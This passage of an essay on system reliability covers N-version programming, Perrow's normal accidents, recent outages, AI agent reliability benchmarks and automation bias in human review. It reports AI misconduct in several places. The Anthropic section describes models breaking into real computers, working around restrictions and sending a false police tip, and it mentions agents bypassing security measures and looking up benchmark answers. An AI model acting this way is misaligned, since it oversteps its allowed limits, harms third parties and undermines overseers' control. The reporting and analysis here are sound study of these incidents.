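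Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming who later co-wrote the standard definitions of fault and failure, rejected the experiment, as did several of his former students. They objected that it used student programmers, a short specification and too little testing, and lacked the strict rules for keeping teams apart that Avižienis considered essential. They said their own six-program experiment at UCLA had produced very few identical faults.

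Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The critics had also used students, and had kept them apart in much the same way. The critics' 64-page specification dictated many of the algorithms, which left less room for the versions to differ. Most importantly, the critics had counted identical faults, but the question was whether programs failed on the same inputs, which different faults can cause. A NASA project with 20 programs then produced the same result as Knight and Leveson's. Its programmers used a method close to the critics' own, and one of the critics was on the team.

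The reply is convincing about independence, at least for small programs written by students, but one objection deserves more weight than Knight and Leveson gave it. A former student of Avižienis argued that several versions do harm only if they agree on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer has also failed. That is true for a rocket in flight, but a railway can usually stop its trains safely. In Gothenburg, the Swedish railways ran two versions of their signalling program, and the signals turned red whenever the two disagreed.

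Extra versions still made failures much rarer in the experiment. On average, a single program failed on 700 inputs in a million, while groups of three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on only about one in a million, so an engineer who relied on independence would have underestimated their failure rate by a factor of nearly forty.

Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could confirm that versions of the best software fail independently. Two versions might both fail only once in ten million hours, so testers could watch them for a century without seeing it happen. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, suggest pairing a complex program with a much simpler backup instead. Engineers estimate how often the complex program fails and how likely the backup is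 to contain any fault at all. If the complex program fails once in 10,000 demands and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the pair should fail at most once in a million demands. This avoids assuming that two faulty programs fail independently, but someone still has to judge how likely the backup is to be perfect.

Writing several versions of a program used to multiply the cost of a project, which was one reason few people did it outside safety-critical work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment with the approach again. But lower costs don't stop the versions from failing on the same inputs.

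### Perrow's normal accidents

Even if we knew exactly how often a system would fail, we would not know what the failures would look like. The best-known explanation of why their form is so hard to predict comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose 1984 book *Normal Accidents* grew out of work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties.

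Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another quickly, with little slack to absorb a problem. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so small faults can combine in a way that nobody has imagined, and the damage spreads before the operators have worked out what is happening.

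Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even though they might be rare. Adding safety devices doesn't necessarily help, since every device is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow also thought that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management, since complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need people to follow a rehearsed plan immediately.

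Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, disagreed with Perrow about how much organisations can do to prevent accidents. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had good safety records despite being complex and fast-moving. The people in these organisations trained constantly, reported their own mistakes and checked each other's work. They also seemed to combine central control with local freedom to act, which Perrow considered impossible. A carrier's crew normally follows a strict hierarchy, but even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations if they see something dangerous.

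The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that had done well, which makes it hard to know whether these habits caused the good record. The arithmetic of testing also applies to organisations, since a few decades without a disaster cannot rule out an average of one a century. But Perrow's theory is hard to test too, because it doesn't specify how often accidents should happen, and people may judge a system complex only after it has surprised them. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in 1993 using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found enough near-disasters to side mostly with Perrow.

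There is less disagreement about prediction than there seems to be. A sailor can stop a landing without having foreseen that particular danger. The Berkeley researchers were describing ways to notice and contain surprises, which would be unnecessary if people could list all the surprises beforehand.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a crash brings down the whole computer. The company regularly sends out small files that describe new kinds of suspicious behaviour.

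In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of file with 21 fields. The software was supposed to compare each field with a value from the computer, but by mistake it supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a combination of this mismatch, a missing safeguard against reading past the end of the list, and a gap in testing. The program that checked new files before release was designed for 21 values, so it did not detect the problem.

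The first files of this type worked. According to Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*, this was partly because their 21st field held a wildcard, which accepts any value, so the software didn't need to look up the missing one. The testers had used wildcards there too. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent a file with a specific entry in the 21st field. The software looked for a 21st value, read whatever was in the next part of memory, and crashed.

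Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers went down, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers crashed each time they restarted, so people had to repair them by hand. The number of computers online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

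This case supports only half of Perrow's theory. The fault was not especially complex, since checking that the two numbers matched would have caught it. But the coupling was extremely tight, because the file went to millions of identical copies of the software almost at once, leaving no time to learn from the first few crashes. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such files in stages, which limits the damage from a bad one even if nobody can predict what will be wrong with it.

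### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power to other companies, is closer to what Perrow had in mind. Many AWS services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Other programs find the database through a directory of internet addresses, which AWS updates automatically. A program called the Planner drew up lists of addresses, and another, the Enactor, entered them in the directory. AWS ran three independent Enactors for safety.

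AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* says the trouble started in northern Virginia at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. One Enactor was running unusually slowly. After it had checked that its list was newer than the one in use, another Enactor entered a much newer list and started deleting old ones. The slow Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new list with its old one. The other Enactor then deleted that old list as out of date, which left DynamoDB's entry in the directory empty. The automatic system could not repair it.

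Engineers restored the entry by hand, and the database was working again by 2:40 a.m. But the system that starts new virtual servers uses DynamoDB to keep track of its physical machines, and many of those records had lapsed because of the outage. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that the renewals timed out and joined the queue again. AWS had no established procedure for this.

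Once new servers could start, they had to wait for their network settings. From 5:30 a.m., this delay caused the programs that distribute traffic among servers to fail their health checks on and off, and automatic systems responded by taking working equipment out of service. The disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., more than eleven hours after engineers had dealt with the original problem. The services affected included the messaging service Signal, which was down for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage*.

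Each Enactor worked as designed, and the failure came from the order in which two of them happened to act. AWS had added the extra Enactors to make the system more reliable, so the failure also fits Perrow's warning about safety devices. An engineer who studied that part of the system closely might have foreseen the clash between the Enactors. It is much harder to believe that anyone could have predicted the whole sequence, from an empty directory entry to healthy equipment going out of service the next morning.

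### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations had outages within a week in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), lists the main ones. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world on 11 November. On 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. A software fault delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. Apple had an outage on 17 November after an internal update, and a classified National Security Agency (NSA) network went down during maintenance the same day.

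Nobody has found a common cause for the outages, though many people suspected one. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft traced its own to a "latent defect" in a network repair it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI was not responsible.

Unrelated events sometimes bunch together. If major outages happened independently at an average of two a month, about two months in every ten years would have six or more. Nobody has a reliable figure for the real average, so it is hard to say how surprising the November cluster was.

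Separate outages can also be indirectly connected, if the same news prompts many organisations to change their systems at once. In October, AI had helped to find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and the authorities had urged everyone to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" after these fixes and that this was what had happened at the NSA. No one has shown that the PHP fixes contributed to the outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple or the Federal Aviation Administration.

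## Are AI models and agents harder to predict than ordinary programs?

An ordinary program usually gives the same result when it starts in the same machine state and receives the same input, so engineers can reproduce a failure, trace it to a fault and check that their repair worked. All of these steps are harder with AI models.

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its output matches examples or earns good scores. Any rules it learns are somewhere in those numbers, not in instructions that someone wrote. A programmer can find out how an airline's refund program treats a missed connection by reading the relevant code. If an AI agent handles the refunds instead, it is given the policy as ordinary text, and the only practical way to find out how it will apply the policy is to test it on many cases.

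A model can also give different answers to the same input. It writes its answer piece by piece, normally picking each piece partly at random from the most likely candidates. Developers can switch off this randomness in many models, but some variation remains because rounding errors in the arithmetic depend partly on how busy the server is. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely candidates ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different piece.

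An ordinary program accepts input only in the forms its designers allowed for, while an agent accepts anything a person can type. The agent may therefore handle a request that nobody foresaw. But two users who want the same thing may get different results because they worded their requests differently.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how much these differences matter. They built agents around 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and tested them on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because other researchers had found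 errors in the rest.

The researchers ran every task five times, with the models' built-in randomness switched off where possible. They then repeated the tasks with reworded requests, with data in a different format, and with tools set to fail 20% of the time. After each task, the agent had to rate its confidence.

Each of their twelve measures runs from 0 to 1. The scores below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains.

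| Quality | Measure | What a high score means | Lowest and highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Choice of actions | Repeated runs use the same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | Repeated runs use them in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Repeated runs cost about the same | 0.68–0.81 |
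| Robustness | Faults | Success continues when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Success continues when data changes format | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Wording | Success continues when the request is reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Tasks rated 80% certain succeed 80% of the time | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Confidence is higher for successes than for failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.75 |
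| | Brier score | Confidence is near 100% for successes and near zero for failures | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | The violations that occur are mild | 0.39–0.88 |

Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five of its runs scores 1, and so does an agent that fails all five. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An agent can therefore score well by failing every time. The weakest agent on the tracker completed only 16.7% of its tasks, but its outcome consistency was 0.80, higher than that of ten other agents.

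An early version of the study scored any mixed result as zero, which made the agents look less consistent than they were. The team has since corrected the formula. It also blocked access to online copies of the GAIA answers after finding that agents had often looked them up directly.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average would hide rare but severe failures. They conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Between the least and the most reliable agent on the tracker, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6%, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

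The two scales are not really comparable, though, because reliability had less room to rise. An agent that failed at most of its tasks already scored 0.69 on reliability. The most reliable agent had closed about 70% of the gap to a perfect score in accuracy and 58% in reliability, so reliability still lags, but by much less than it appears from the raw scores.

Most of the difference between those two agents is in predictability, which rises from 0.43 to 0.84. Newer models are much better calibrated, so their confidence is closer to their actual rate of success. They have improved less in discrimination, which is how well their confidence separates the tasks they complete from the tasks they fail. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and completes 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which tasks will fail. The most accurate agent on the tracker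 is close to this, having completed 80% of its tasks and scored 0.54 for discrimination, barely better than chance.

The agents coped well with broken tools, often by trying again or finding a workaround. An ordinary program can do this only if a programmer has written code for it. Rewording the tasks caused more failures, and even the most reliable agent lost about a sixth of its successes. The effect was larger on GAIA than on τ-bench, probably because τ-bench's airline agent has only a few sensible actions to choose from. On the open web, where GAIA agents look for answers, a slightly different reading of a question can start a completely different search.

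The tracker does not yet cover the strongest models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The test measured quality, not consistency, so the newest models might still be more consistent than their predecessors.

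In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that agents will be perfectly reliable within three years, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. They acknowledge that agents would get there if reliability kept rising in a straight line. They also think that an agent working alone where the stakes are high would need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before its unpredictability stopped mattering.

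### Do small errors add up over a long task?

One argument for such strict requirements is that agents work in many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, then over n steps:

P(success) = p^n

If an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step, its chance of completing 69 steps is 0.99^69, or about 50%. To complete all 69 steps 99% of the time, it could fail only about one step in 6,900.

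The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. If one task in ten is hard, and the agent gets 10% of the steps in that task wrong but makes no mistakes on the others, its average error rate is still 1% a step, yet it completes about 90% of 69-step tasks. If mistakes are independent but the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten, it completes about 93%. But the agent can't repair mistakes it can't undo, and it may be impossible to take back an email or a refund.

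METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long tasks take a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. It calls this the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, which is usually shorter than a person's. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, mostly in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

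An agent succeeds at about half of the tasks at its 50% horizon, so the result of any one of them is as uncertain as a coin toss. As models improve, they become more reliable on short tasks, and the 50% horizon moves to longer ones. If people respond by giving agents longer tasks, they may be surprised as often as before.

Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) collects METR figures that give GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. If GPT-5 had made independent mistakes at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. It therefore failed on short tasks more often than the compounding formula implies, and its success rate fell more gradually as tasks got longer.

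METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how GPT-5 performed on repeated attempts at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This suggests that success depended heavily on the kind of task and only partly on luck. Anyone who can recognise the tasks that an agent always completes can rely on it for those, even if its average success rate is 50%.

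METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. Showing a 99% success rate with 99% confidence takes about 460 successes in a row, by the same arithmetic as for failure-free tests of ordinary software.

The 50% figures are also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly changed the doubling time. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that tasks that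 take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Agents seem to do worse on everyday work than on METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents perform in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on models in training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

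In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for work inside the two companies. The ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, compared with more than 26 hours from Naam's own extrapolation of METR's results. Critics have objected that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But if agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take a few hours and still fail at a fifth of those that take 12 minutes, a task's length is a poor guide to whether they will fail at it.

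### Are the errors systematic or erratic?

An agent that always makes the same mistake is easier to manage than one that makes a different mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of error models make. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 100 milligrams. One model answers 110 every time. Another answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half, so it is right on average but never right in practice. Both have the same mean squared error, 100, which divides into two parts:

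error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from each other. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model, whose error is all bias, and 1 for the second, whose error is all variance.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, usually running each question at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions, programming, and questions about how an AI system should behave. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their errors was erratic.

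Hard questions take longer, which could explain this result, so the researchers also compared different runs on the same question. Longer-than-average runs were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were more erratic. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes erratic errors, since a model whose reasoning has gone wrong may take longer to finish.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the share of error that was erratic fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. This share can rise even when the number of erratic errors falls. For example, if total error falls from 100 to 40 and the erratic part falls from 50 to 30, the erratic share rises from 50% to 75%.

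Averaging several answers reduces erratic errors. With ten answers, the variance falls to about a tenth, but the bias stays the same, much as a vote among separately written programs could not remove the mistakes they shared. Averaging is also impractical for many actions, such as cancelling a customer's booking, which an agent can do only once.

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes from 2025 models and mostly from tasks with a clear right answer, where the developers' aim was not in dispute. They warn that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, systematic error could come to dominate as the model improves. Leveson's point about requirements applies here too, because a more capable model will pursue a wrong requirement more accurately.

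### Two disclosures by Anthropic

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

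The wrong connection was an ordinary fault that somebody could have found by checking the configuration. It led to break-ins only when combined with a false instruction and models that carried on despite the evidence. This combination fits Perrow's account of normal accidents. Since the models made a similar misjudgement in four incidents, their part in the accidents looks more systematic than erratic. But these four cases came to light because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often a model in the same position would have stopped.

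Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, drew a related lesson from a separate incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents got past internal security measures to finish their work, which colleagues would consider unreasonable if a person did it. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) argues that we can usually predict our coworkers because we know how people behave, and that this knowledge is a poor guide to agents. Hochstein expects more capable agents to be even harder to understand. The Princeton results only partly support this, because larger models were often less consistent from run to run but better calibrated.

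On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's October report, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

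A false tip is hard to detect from the sender's side because nothing crashes. The agent fills in a form, the website accepts it, and the step looks like a success. As with Intrado's alarms, the useful thing to check is the outcome, in this case whether any of the agent's actions during a test have reached a real website. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which limits the damage even when nobody can predict what a model will try.

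## Does adding a person make the combined system safer?

The MABA-MABA trap is the assumption that having a person check a machine's work is the remedy for its unpredictable mistakes. The assumption is tempting because most of the reasoning behind it is true: people notice things that machines miss, so the two together should make fewer mistakes than the machine alone.

### The missing premise

Lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" go back to a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the original list in full. Fitts's group thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning from particular cases and using judgement. They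 thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly, calculating and doing many things at once.

Crootof and colleagues give a modern version. Algorithms are fast, consistent and cheap to copy, but they break down in situations unlike the ones their designers had in mind. People are flexible and can explain themselves, but they get tired and bored, and they treat similar cases differently. (Consistency is no longer such a safe entry on the machine's side, since AI agents often succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next.)

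The argument for adding a person is that the machine is bad at some parts of the task and a person is good at those parts, so the two together will be good at all of it. This follows only if both keep their strengths when they work together and the combination introduces no new errors. Lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely state these assumptions, let alone check them.

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that giving a machine part of a job changes the rest of the job too, because people change their habits and skills to fit the machine. Suppose a hospital installs a program that flags patients who may have sepsis. Nurses who used to look over every patient may start to concentrate on the flagged ones. They are as good at recognising a sick patient as before, but they spend less time looking at the patients the program has missed. Dekker and Woods think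 designers should ask how people and machines can "get along together" instead of asking who does what.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough description of what engineers choose to automate, and complain that its critics offer no clear alternative. That may be fair, but it doesn't supply the missing premise. They also show that Fitts's group foresaw the problem. The group's 1951 report urged great caution about assuming that people could monitor a complex automatic machine and take over if it broke down. In 1962, Fitts called trying to make such a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

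### How good does the checker have to be?

Suppose a machine gets 2% of cases wrong and a person reviews every case. The person catches 80% of the machine's errors but wrongly overrules 1% of its correct results. In 10,000 cases, the machine makes 200 errors, and 40 remain after review. The person also spoils 98 of the 9,800 correct results, so the combined system makes 138 errors, a rate of 1.38% compared with 2% for the machine alone.

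Now suppose automation bias, the tendency to go along with the machine, cuts the share of errors the reviewer catches to 20%. This leaves 160 of the machine's errors, plus the 98 the reviewer added. The error rate is then 2.58%, so the system would be safer without the reviewer.

In general, if the machine is wrong with probability m, and the person catches a share c of its errors and overrules a share w of its correct results, then:

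total error = m(1 − c) + (1 − m)w

The person reduces the total only if mc is greater than (1 − m)w, which is the same as:

c / w > (1 − m) / m

For a machine that is wrong 2% of the time, the right-hand side is 49. The person has to be more than 49 times as likely to overrule a wrong result as a right one. With w at 1%, that means catching more than 49% of the errors. The requirement becomes much stricter as the machine improves:

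| Machine's error rate | Share of its errors a person must catch to break even, if w is 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 2% | 49% |
| 1% | 99% |
| 0.5% | Impossible |

The example is a little unfair to the reviewer because it lowers c but leaves w unchanged. A reviewer who defers to the machine more often will probably also overrule fewer of its correct results. If w also fell by three-quarters, to 0.25%, the total would be about 1.85%, still slightly better than no review. Automation bias makes review less useful, but it makes the system worse than the machine alone only if reviewers still add more errors than they catch.

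The formula also counts every error equally. Refusing a safe command may delay a programmer by a few seconds, while approving a dangerous one could delete a customer database. If each of the machine's errors does ten times as much harm as each of the person's, catching 4.9% of the machine's errors is enough to break even at a 2% error rate. Even a poor reviewer can therefore be worth having when the machine's mistakes do much more harm than the reviewer's.

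### Attention and rare errors

Psychologists have long studied whether people can catch enough errors. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, investigated why radar operators missed signals late in their watches. He had people watch a pointer that jumped round a blank dial once a second, and press a key when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed about one in six double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half-hours.

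People also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Together, the table and this finding suggest that as a machine improves and its errors become rarer, a reviewer has to catch a larger share of them to be of any use, but is likely to catch a smaller share.

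Neither experiment involved a machine that gave advice. People have less reason to look for themselves when a machine advises them. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that people monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to both experts and beginners, and simple practice doesn't prevent it.

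### Automation bias in the laboratory

Skitka's *Automation*, a late-1990s report for NASA, describes one of the clearest experiments on automation bias. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever an event needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

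The aid gave correct advice on 88 of the 100 events, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and the gauges were always right, so the students had the information they needed to catch its errors.

They often didn't. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce. Students without it missed only 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Even so, they did better overall:

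| Events | Correct responses without the aid | Correct responses with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

(The averages in the middle rows follow from Skitka's totals and error counts. They flatter the students without the aid somewhat, because any response to a missed event counted as noticing it, and they had no wrong instructions to follow.)

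Students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the others, so giving them the aid was better than withholding it.

If the aid had acted on its own advice, it would have got 88 of the 100 events right. The students who supervised it got only 88.7, because they corrected 5.6 of its 12 errors but failed to carry out about five of its 88 correct recommendations. A pair that combined the strengths of both would have got nearly all 100 right.

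On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%, so they did not simply trust it too much. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors, which suggests that they knew it was unreliable but still treated monitoring as its job.

In a second experiment, Skitka compared people working alone with people working in pairs. The second person made no difference to either kind of error. Telling people to verify the aid's advice made no difference either, and neither did showing the word "Verify" next to it on the screen. Explaining automation bias beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but didn't help them notice the events that the aid had missed.

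Students in a simulator have little at stake, but Mosier, Skitka and Heers found both kinds of error in airline pilots too. Making pilots accountable as part of the experiment had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer mistakes. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing indications that would have confirmed what the automation told them but had not been there, so they would sincerely report having checked.

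Experience seems to reduce the harm from wrong suggestions but not remove it. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

### Trials with language models

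Language models produce fluent explanations, which might make their errors easier to spot or more persuasive. In several trials, researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without a model's help, or with advice of different quality.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a study in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Some saw only correct advice from a language model. The others saw advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The first group scored about 85% on diagnosis and the second about 73%, although both groups were free to ignore the advice.

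Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found something similar in a 2023 study of 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, then the leading model, the consultants who used it produced much better work than those who didn't. But on a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, about 84% of the consultants without the model found the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who had it.

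People can also fail by ignoring good advice. In a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave difficult written cases to 50 American doctors, half of whom could consult GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. The trouble seems to have been a high w in the formula, since the doctors had access to a more accurate diagnostic tool and made little use of it.

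Machine advice can also work well. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI help, which cut their errors by more than two-thirds. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors to automation bias. The pattern was the same in Skitka's simulator, but the gain was smaller.

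### What 106 experiments found

These results look contradictory partly because they concern different questions. A hospital that already employs doctors wants to know whether AI will help them. A regulator who wants doctors to check an AI system needs to know whether the doctors will improve its results. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use "synergy" only when a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. They treat it as a more demanding goal than catching errors or taking over when the machine fails.

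In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT published a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In each experiment, researchers had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' g. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 is a large one.

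On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The results depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the pair beat both by 0.46, but where the AI did better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One likely reason is that people who are better than the AI at a task can tell when to ignore it, while people who are worse at the task are guessing. The kind of task mattered too. Pairs fell short by 0.27 on decisions, such as classifying images or making forecasts, but came out 0.19 ahead when creating something, such as text. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the gain on those could have been chance.

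Most of the experiments used systems far weaker than the models of 2026, so the average of 0.23 is a poor guide to what a doctor or programmer would achieve with a current one. The pattern in the exceptions may well still hold, which would be discouraging because AI now outperforms people at many more tasks than it did in 2023.

Later work suggests that some of the shortfall came from the design of the experiments. Julian Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same studies in 2025 and found that most never told participants whether their answers were right. Pairs did relatively better in the studies with this feedback, particularly when the AI also explained its advice. Explanations without feedback were associated with worse results. This makes sense, since people need to know how a machine's advice turned out to learn when to trust it. But the analysis compared different studies, which may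 have differed in other ways too. Many overseers also get no feedback. A bank clerk who approves an automated refusal, for example, may never hear whether the customer would have repaid the loan.

### Approving an agent's commands

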